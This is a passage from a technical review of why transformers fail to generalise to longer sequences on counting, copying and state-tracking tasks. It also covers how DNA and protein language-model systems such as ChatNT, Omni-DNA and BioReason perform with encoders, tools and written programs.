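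Parity fails for a similar reason. A program can compare the number of ones with 0, 2, 4 and so on, but each program contains only a fixed number of these comparisons. Huang and colleagues show that a program can, however, check whether a string has even length, because it can tell odd positions from even ones. C-RASP also covers strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order, a context-sensitive language that needs only counting.

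A transformer can still learn to find the last occurrence at the lengths in its training data, for instance by giving later positions higher scores. But as the sequence grows, the scores have to separate more positions, which requires larger weights or greater precision.

### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues proved that a transformer trained by an idealised learner will generalise to longer sequences if a C-RASP program for the task exists. Among the transformers that fit every input up to length $n/2$ perfectly, this learner chooses one that is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. Once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$. The theorem covers transformers with learned position vectors or none. It gives no guarantee for real training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an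 extension, C\*-RASP, for alphabets that grow with the input.

The theorem also gives no bound on how large $n$ must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) found bounds for some small programs. It also proved that computing such a bound for any class of rules is equivalent to deciding whether two descriptions in the class mean the same thing, which is impossible for context-free grammars. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general either, and found exponential bounds for a restricted version. A developer whose model is perfect up to 1,000 symbols therefore can't in general calculate whether 1,000 was long enough.

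C-RASP has been a good predictor of how trained transformers generalise. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that none exists for the other four. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from each language. The transformers generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 only on the 13 languages with programs.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) went further in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, giving an efficient algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. They tested 125 languages, again training on up to 50 symbols, and tested on up to 500. Accuracy stayed almost perfect on languages with a program and collapsed soon after the training length on the others. The results come from runs that reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, after up to 1,000 attempts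 per language, so they show whether a successful model generalises, not how easily a model succeeds.

One of their examples compares two similar languages. The first allows any sequence of the blocks ab and bbaa, and the second allows any sequence of ab and aabb. Transformers trained on the two performed very differently on longer strings, and by the algebraic criterion the first has a program and the second does not. The last letter of a block identifies the block in the first language but not in the second, where both blocks end in b.

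### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

All of these networks were small and started from random weights. A large language model has seen trillions of symbols of text, which might have taught it operations that small transformers don't learn. *Born a Transformer* tests this with simple tasks for which C-RASP gives a clear prediction:

| Task | Input | Answer | Program exists? | Fine-tuned GPT-2 on longer inputs |
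|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol after or before a unique symbol | m k 5 p, query k | 5 or m | Yes | Perfect |
| Symbol after or before the first occurrence | m k 5 p k 7, query k | 5 or m | Yes | Perfect |
| Symbol after or before the last occurrence | m k 5 p k 7, query k | 7 or p | No | Accuracy drops |
| Copying distinct symbols, forwards or backwards | m k 5 | m k 5 or 5 k m | Yes | Perfect |
| Copying repeated symbols, forwards or backwards | k k 5 | k k 5 or 5 k k | No | Accuracy drops |

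Theory predicts no difference between left and right, since a program exists for both directions or for neither.

Veitsman and colleagues first prompted Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with five solved examples and strings of 10 to 50 characters. Every model was better at retrieving the character to the right of a given one than the character to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. These gaps remained when the prompt contained only examples and no words such as "right" or "forward". They were smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models but did not disappear.

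The prompted models departed from the theory in two other ways. They copied repeated symbols forwards almost perfectly, although no program exists for this, and they were poor at finding the first occurrence, although a program exists for that. Pretraining had evidently strengthened some operations but not others, probably according to how useful they are for predicting text. The near-perfect copying doesn't contradict the theory, however, because the theory is about arbitrary lengths and the sequences tested were short.

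To separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, the researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The left-right gap largely disappeared, and the model kept perfect accuracy on exactly those tasks for which a program exists. On the others, it made errors on longer inputs even though it had also reached zero training loss. In the retrieval tests, the query symbol occurred only in the first half of the sequence, so the model couldn't succeed by looking near the end.

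This is good evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that pretraining left weak but doesn't create one the architecture lacks. However, it comes from a single model of an old design, with learned position vectors. Most current models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. Veitsman and colleagues trained small transformers with rotary encodings from scratch, and these mostly followed the same pattern. The exception was copying distinct symbols, which didn't generalise perfectly when they trained the model on it directly. They got a correct result only by applying a retrieval model repeatedly, so training may not find a program even when one exists.

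### The circuit behind the asymmetry

The operation that favours the right has a known mechanism, the induction circuit, made of two attention heads in different layers. Take m k 5 p with the query k:

1. A head in an early layer copies to each position the symbol just before it. The position of the 5 now also holds the information "preceded by k".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the query k searches for positions preceded by k. It attends to the 5 and copies it as the answer.

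To return the symbol on the left, the model needs an anti-induction head, the mirror image of an induction head. This head finds the earlier k and copies the predecessor stored there, m. The two circuits are equally complicated, but continuing a phrase is useful in text much more often than reciting it backwards.

Veitsman and colleagues tested the explanation by disabling each kind of head. Without induction heads, forward copying failed and backward copying was hardly affected, while disabling anti-induction heads had the reverse effect. In the fine-tuned models, removing the relevant heads cut accuracy to zero. Fine-tuning on forward copying had strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying had strengthened the anti-induction heads. The circuits therefore help cause the models' behaviour on these tasks, and the difference in their strength is a plausible source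 of the asymmetry.

The circuit also explains why repeated symbols cause trouble. In m k 5 p k 7, both the 5 and the 7 are preceded by k. If the induction head matches only on the preceding symbol, it gives each about half of its attention and outputs a mixture of the two.

### Copying errors in long text

When symbols repeat, a model can still copy correctly by matching longer stretches of context. This works well on ordinary text. Llama and Qwen reproduced 500-token paragraphs from recent research papers without a mistake. To remove the help that meaning gives, Veitsman and colleagues then generated paragraphs of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text, with some words and sentences repeated.

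The models now made errors, and almost all of these began at an ambiguous token, one that had different successors elsewhere in the paragraph. In one case, the passage ended with "magnam", but "velit" had followed that word earlier in the text. The model wrote "velit" and went on to repeat a whole phrase. About 45% of the distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, so if errors had begun at random, many would have started at unambiguous tokens.

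Direction also mattered in a more practical test. Given a list of 10 to 25 changes from a software project's history, Llama 3 models listed them almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse order. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even on shorter lists, so the researchers left them out.

DNA is close to the worst case for this kind of copying because it has only four letters and no ordinary meaning to guide the model. Veitsman and colleagues give it as an example of text that models may copy unreliably. Unreliable copying is another possible reason, besides tokenisation, why Gemini cited DNA subsequences that weren't in its input. It also weakens the case for written reasoning as a remedy, because a model that works through a long string step by step has to keep finding its place among identical symbols.

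### Tracking a state that keeps changing

Research from 2026 has moved from single languages to state tracking, in which a model follows variables through a long series of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) sorts these problems into four levels and tests each with a benchmark called StateBench. Transformers and recurrent models with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested on sequences of up to 64,000.

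| Kind of update | Example | Transformers, from scratch | Recurrent models, from scratch | Closed models, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | let x = 4 | Accurate at training lengths, worse beyond | Perfect | Strong |
| Overwritten | x = 2 | Accurate at training lengths, worse beyond | Perfect | Strong |
| Changed from its own value | x = x + 5 | Fail beyond training lengths | Perfect | Chance by 10,000–64,000 tokens |
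| Swapped with another | x, y = y, x | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Perfect at training lengths, worse beyond | Chance by 10,000–64,000 tokens |

Parity belongs to the third level, since each 1 adds one to a count that returns to zero at two. Finding the last occurrence belongs to the second, since the current value of x is whatever followed the latest "x =". Swaps are hardest because their order matters. Starting from 1, 2, 3, swapping the first two and then the last two gives 2, 3, 1, while the opposite order gives 3, 1, 2. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track swaps among five items over arbitrarily long inputs.

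The recurrent models in the study use Gated DeltaNet, a design whose state is a matrix $S$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

One can think of the key $k_t$ as a variable's name and of $v_t$ as its new value. Let $k_t$ have length 1 and the gate $\alpha_t$ be 1. With $\beta_t = 1$, the update overwrites the variable, because the first term erases the value $S$ stored under that name and the second writes the new one. With $\beta_t = 2$, the first term reverses the sign of the stored value, so a model that does this at every 1 in the input can track parity. If $k_t$ points along the difference between two variables' names, the same sign reversal swaps their contents.

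The version that limits $\beta_t$ to at most 1 also succeeded at the third level, which was surprising because earlier theory had ruled out parity for such models. That theory assumed exact arithmetic, and the paper proves that rounding makes some repeating patterns possible.

Without position encodings, the transformers' accuracy fell as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. With rotary encodings, it held until about ten times that length, then fell.

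C-RASP covers problems of this kind, so the failure on variables written only once is unexpected. One likely reason is that attention spreads over more positions as sequences get longer. If one position scores 7 and all the others score 0, it gets 96% of the attention among 50 positions but only 18% among 5,000. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers can fail on longer strings when they must focus on a single position, and proposed multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length. Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes this scaling, which ordinary transformers lack.

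Pretraining on text didn't give models a general method either. The study tested two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was a pure transformer and the other was a hybrid that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both reached only about 90% on overwritten variables and scored at chance on swaps, at every length. The hybrid architecture can represent swaps, and small hybrids learned them when trained on them directly, so pretraining on text evidently didn't teach the skill. The models also did much better when the updates resembled a familiar benchmark than when they described the same changes in spreadsheet cells.

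The closed models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna. Their strong results on overwritten variables qualify the conclusion of *Born a Transformer*, since no C-RASP program exists for that task. These models train on very long inputs, so tens of thousands of tokens may be within their training length. Veitsman and colleagues had already asked whether the limit would matter for models trained this way. But on problems like parity, all four still fell to chance at the longest inputs.

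Transformers also tended not to learn one procedure for all lengths in other recent work. In experiments on combining permutations, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learned largely separate solutions for each length, and that Mamba did so to a lesser extent. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the same kind of task as program traces that occasionally print the variables, which is closer to how language models train. Transformers still failed, while suitable linear recurrent models succeeded. But when some of the updates weren't fully visible in the text, the linear models could do worse than older, non-linear recurrent networks.

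## Can an added encoder or a written program supply what the language model lacks?

A language model can classify a structured sequence using vectors from a specialised encoder, a network pretrained on that kind of data, or by writing a program that reads the sequence. Systems of both kinds classify some sequences very well, but it is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from the language model, which may add only a way to ask questions in English.

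### ChatNT: a DNA encoder behind a chat model

Richard, de Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *ChatNT*, joined the Nucleotide Transformer to Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. A question about a DNA sequence passes through five steps:

1. The Nucleotide Transformer cuts the DNA into six-letter tokens and turns each into a vector. It can take 2,048 tokens, or about 12,000 letters.
2. A small network converts these vectors to the size that Vicuna uses for words.
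3. An attention layer condenses them into 64 vectors. It also reads the user's question, so a question about promoters can draw different information from the DNA than one about splice sites.
4. The program inserts the 64 vectors into the prompt at the place where the user mentioned the sequence.
5. Vicuna writes the answer in English.

Training adjusts the encoder and the condensing layer but leaves Vicuna frozen. With only one or four vectors instead of 64, the DNA had too little effect on the frozen model's answers.

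A single ChatNT model averaged a Matthews correlation of 0.77 on the 18 tasks of the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark. ChatNT's encoder, fine-tuned separately on each task with an ordinary classification layer, averaged 0.69. *Nucleotide Transformer*, the paper that introduced the encoder, reports almost the same score, 0.683, for a convolutional network with 28 million parameters trained from scratch. So ChatNT improves on the encoder's accuracy as well as giving it an interface.

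It is less clear that the English model caused the gain. A version of ChatNT whose condensing layer couldn't see the question scored 0.71, so 0.06 of the 0.08 gain came from telling that layer which task it was doing. An ordinary network with one output layer per task would also have this information. Richard and colleagues credit the gain to learning many tasks through one objective in natural language, but they don't compare ChatNT with the same encoder trained on all 18 tasks without a language model.

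On a broader set of 27 tasks, ChatNT performed about as well as specialised models overall. It did much worse on plant enhancers than AgroNT, a model pretrained on 48 plant genomes. This suggests that the encoder's training data limits the system.

A chat interface also doesn't show how confident the classifier is. Richard and colleagues calculated a probability from how likely the model was to give each of a set of positive answers and a set of negative ones. On an open chromatin task, only about 25% of the sequences rated at 0.5 were positive, and a correction fitted on the training data largely fixed this.

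ChatNT clearly uses the DNA. When Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) shuffled its input sequences in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, its accuracy on splice donors fell from 98.8% to 50.2%, which is chance level. But its answers explain very little. Ying and colleagues scored models on how much of the relevant biological evidence they cited, and ChatNT cited none on epigenetic marks, the task where it had by far the best correlation. They suspect that it relies on shortcuts. Its short answers are weak evidence of that, because its training answers were short too. InstaDeep's *Talking biology with ChatNT* (2025) analysed which letters influenced the answers and found GT and AG at splice sites and the TATA signal in promoters.

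### Omni-DNA: a DNA model that learns a few words

In *Omni-DNA*, Li, Subasri and colleagues (2025) trained transformers designed like language models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on DNA alone. They then added tokens for questions such as "is this a promoter?" and for the answers, and fine-tuned one model on several tasks at once.

Adding tokens disturbs what the model has learned, because every new token takes some probability from the old ones:

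$$p_{\text{new}}(t) = p_{\text{old}}(t) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + N/O}$$

Here $O$ and $N$ are the sums of the exponentiated scores of the old and the new tokens. If $N$ is a quarter of $O$, every old token loses a fifth of its probability. Li and colleagues therefore recommend adding as few tokens as possible. They also add noise to the token vectors during fine-tuning and repeat the class label several times in each target answer, so that the label counts for more in the training error.

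One such model, trained on ten histone-mark tasks together, had a higher average accuracy than copies fine-tuned on each task separately. The model was not pretrained on English, so shared training on related tasks can raise accuracy by itself. The same effect could explain part of ChatNT's gain.

Li and colleagues also tested Omni-DNA in the usual way, with a separate output layer for each task, and it came first on 18 of 26 tasks. The largest version averaged 0.767 on the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, with some tasks scored by Matthews correlation and others by F1. Bo and colleagues' reported scores for ConvNova, the convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters, average 0.764 on the same measures. Omni-DNA's size therefore adds little accuracy, and its advantage is that one model can serve many tasks.

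### BioReason: does the language model use the encoder?

*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) froze the DNA encoder, either Evo 2 or the Nucleotide Transformer, and trained the language model, Qwen3, the opposite of ChatNT. A trained matrix converts the encoder's vectors to the size Qwen3 uses, and Qwen3 receives them between two markers before the question. Qwen3 is trained with LoRA on worked examples whose reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote.

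The main task has 1,449 questions drawn from KEGG, a database of biological pathways. Each question gives a normal and an altered stretch of DNA, the gene and its pathway, and the system must pick the resulting disease from 37. The other tasks are to predict whether a genetic change is harmful and whether DNA is open in 20 sets of cell measurements. The table shows accuracy, except for macro F1 in the last row. The encoder is Evo 2 in the first three rows and Enformer in the last.

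| Task | Encoder with a classification layer | Qwen3-4B, DNA as text | Encoder and Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease caused by a variant | 88.3% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| Variants in genes, harmful or benign | 70.1% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| Insertions, deletions and similar changes | 76.2% | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Open chromatin | 0.172 | 0.190 | 0.337 |

The combined system came first on every task. It reached 98.3% on diseases after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, but the text-only model didn't get this extra training.

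The encoder-only baselines are weak. On the disease task, the encoder saw neither the gene nor the pathway. On all four tasks, the researchers trained only a small layer on top of the frozen encoder, while the combined system also adapts a language model with 4 billion parameters. The combined system's gain could therefore come from the extra trained layers rather than from what Qwen3 learned from text. Testing a copy of Qwen3 with random weights would separate these two explanations. The Enformer result is also suspicious, because a text model reading raw letters beat a network whose original training included predicting open chromatin.

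Fang and colleagues tested whether the disease predictions depend on the DNA at all. In all but 165 of the 1,449 questions, the accompanying text always appears with the same disease, so a model that has learned the pairing can ignore the DNA. When they shuffled the DNA, accuracy stayed at 84.7%, although 7% of the answers changed. When they combined the DNA vectors from one question with the text from another, the answer followed the text 97.9% of the time. They had to retrain the models because the originals were not public. The retrained models scored well below the published 98.3%, so the original system may have used the DNA more.

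The DNA vectors added only a little on this benchmark. On the 165 questions that the text doesn't settle, a linear probe on the vectors reached 73.6%, against 70.8% for a text-only predictor. The difference is about five questions, and one gene accounts for 98 of the 165.

The written reasoning did not reliably show what the model had used to reach its answers. Fallahpour and colleagues present an example in which the reasoning begins by identifying a change from C to G, and they see this kind of explanation as a core strength. When Fang and colleagues tested the version trained with reinforcement learning, the reasoning gave a change from T to C in all 145 answers, even when the DNA was shuffled, and was right for 7.2% of the substitutions. Fallahpour and colleagues had rewarded the model for a correct disease, a short answer and the right format, but not for describing the DNA correctly.

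Fang and colleagues then trained the model to name the changed letters. It named them correctly 67.1% of the time, but only 12.2% of the time when the DNA was shuffled, so it was now responding to the sequence. Shuffling still lowered its accuracy on diseases by only 2.1 points. The new skill also came mostly from memorisation. On genomes that weren't in the training data, a model of this kind named the letters correctly 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always giving the most common pair.

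The test on harmful variants in genes is better evidence for the encoder. Fallahpour and colleagues tested on chromosome 8 and trained on the other chromosomes, so the model couldn't have memorised the test genes from its fine-tuning data. Qwen3-4B scored 49.0% with the DNA as text and 80.2% with Evo 2's vectors. Fang and colleagues didn't repeat this test.

Results on proteins suggest that a language model ignores an encoder mainly when the prompt already contains most of the answer. BioReason-Pro receives vectors from ESM3, a protein model, and predicted functions as text. Shuffling the protein left its score almost unchanged (0.855 against 0.856), although the vectors did contain useful information. A probe on the vectors that reached the language model predicted whether related proteins bind DNA with an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.736 for BioReason-Pro. Prot2Text-V2, whose text input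 is only the protein's name and group of organisms, followed the sequence in 97.0% of cases where the two conflicted.

### What the language model can lose

ChatNT keeps Vicuna's general abilities because it leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. Training the language model can damage those abilities. *Technical Report I* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Calpha, which adds ESM2's vectors to Qwen3.5-9B and connects Qwen to a network that predicts protein structures. The team trained all of Qwen's weights, with three quarters of the language training on protein tasks and one quarter on general text and reasoning. Accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or 25 fewer correct answers.

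The language model did not make the predictions better either. On three test sets, Calpha's structures scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A system that passed ESM2's vectors straight to the structure network scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917. The two systems also differed in how long they trained and in the sequence lengths they trained on, so the gap can't be attributed to Qwen alone. Here the language model added a conversational interface but with some loss of accuracy, though predicting a structure is a different task from classification.

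### Writing a program instead

A program needs no training to apply a rule exactly. This one finds the best match to a motif on either strand of a DNA fragment:

```python
def best_match(dna, motif):
    other = dna[::-1].translate(str.maketrans("ACGT", "TGCA"))
    starts = range(len(dna) - len(motif) + 1)
    return max(sum(a == b for a, b in zip(s[i:], motif))
               for s in (dna, other) for i in starts)
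```

A motif-scanning program has two of the architectural priors of specialised DNA models, because it applies the same comparison at every position and treats both strands alike. For the 14-letter CTCF motif in a 100-letter fragment, it tries 174 placements and compares 2,436 pairs of letters. A chatbot without tools has to do something equivalent inside its network or in its written reasoning. The same goes for grammars, where a parser takes a fraction of a second on strings that every model in the earlier tests failed on.

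A high score with tools shows only that the whole system is accurate. A tester has to switch the tools off to find out whether the model can classify the sequence itself, and has to check which programs the model ran, and whether they suited the task, to find out whether it can choose the right tool. In the enhancer test by Duan and colleagues, a list of motifs made GPT-5.2 much more accurate, but the researchers had run the motif search themselves, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have run the search on its own.

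Few published experiments give the same model the same classification task with and without code. The closest evidence comes from SeqQA2, a set of questions about DNA and protein sequences that includes calculations such as GC content. According to *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), four models scored between 31.6% and 64.8% when they answered directly. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 75.0% inside a system that turns each question into explicit operations on the sequence. Some of the remaining errors came from misreading what to calculate, which a program can't fix.

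*LABBench2* (2026), which introduced these questions, also found that tools greatly improved scores, probably because models could run code, and narrowed the gap between models. Scores stayed very low when a model first had to fetch the sequence from a database, so a model with a suitable tool can still fail to give it the right input.

How the sequence reaches the program also seems to matter. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on cloning questions, which often involve 3,000 letters or more, when the sequence came as a file than when it was in the prompt. A program can open a file directly, but the model has to copy a sequence from the prompt into the code, and it may copy DNA unreliably. The paper attributes the difference to input length, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

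Other comparisons point the same way, with less detail on classification:

- In *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B did consistently worse on two classification tasks without tools. The drop was smaller than on tasks that ask for a number, where errors became extreme.
- An updated test in *ToolUniverse* (2025) found that extra scientific tools substantially improved agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The questions covered sequences and database lookups.
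- Outside biology, *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that code raised GPT-5 from 92.4% to 97.2% on a simple comparison task. Code helped most on the hardest search problems.

A system can be accurate even if the model hasn't learned to do the task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a symbolic task that gets harder with depth. Two Qwen3 models could run code at a depth of 31. The researchers then tested them at a depth of 32 with code disabled and the earlier exchange still in view. Accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, and further attempts didn't help.

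### Programs that feed a small classifier

Many classes have no known rule that a language model could write down. The model can instead write short programs that compute features of each sequence, and a simple statistical classifier can learn from labelled examples how to weigh them. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a system of this kind for DNA and RNA. The system's predictions are easy to inspect because every feature is a readable piece of code.

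On the task where the written programs helped most, models with only ten features still had a large advantage over models without the programs. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 led to similar accuracy and found the same signal in the sequences, differing mainly in how reliably their code ran. The language model proposes what to measure, the labels determine how much each measurement counts, and no language model has to process the sequences at prediction time. An agent can also tune an existing specialised model, as in *GenomeHarness*.

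### Training a model on what the tools found

A language model can learn to do some of what tools do for it, using only its own weights. The benchmark by Ying and colleagues includes only questions that a Claude agent with tools had answered correctly, and the same model without tools did poorly on the DNA questions. This selection exaggerates what tools add, but the results still show that the model couldn't reproduce those answers alone.

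Ying and colleagues then used such agents to generate training data. They gave a copy of a Qwen3.5 model the agent's answer and the evidence behind it. This copy guided the training of the original model token by token, while the original saw only the question. After training on about 10,000 records, the models needed no tools. Average coverage of the biological evidence improved at all five sizes, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and average prediction scores rose on all six tasks for the two largest. The 27-billion model beat a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 without this training on five of the six. Tool-using agents also supplied the benchmark's reference evidence, so part of the gain in coverage may come from learning which facts such agents tend to cite.
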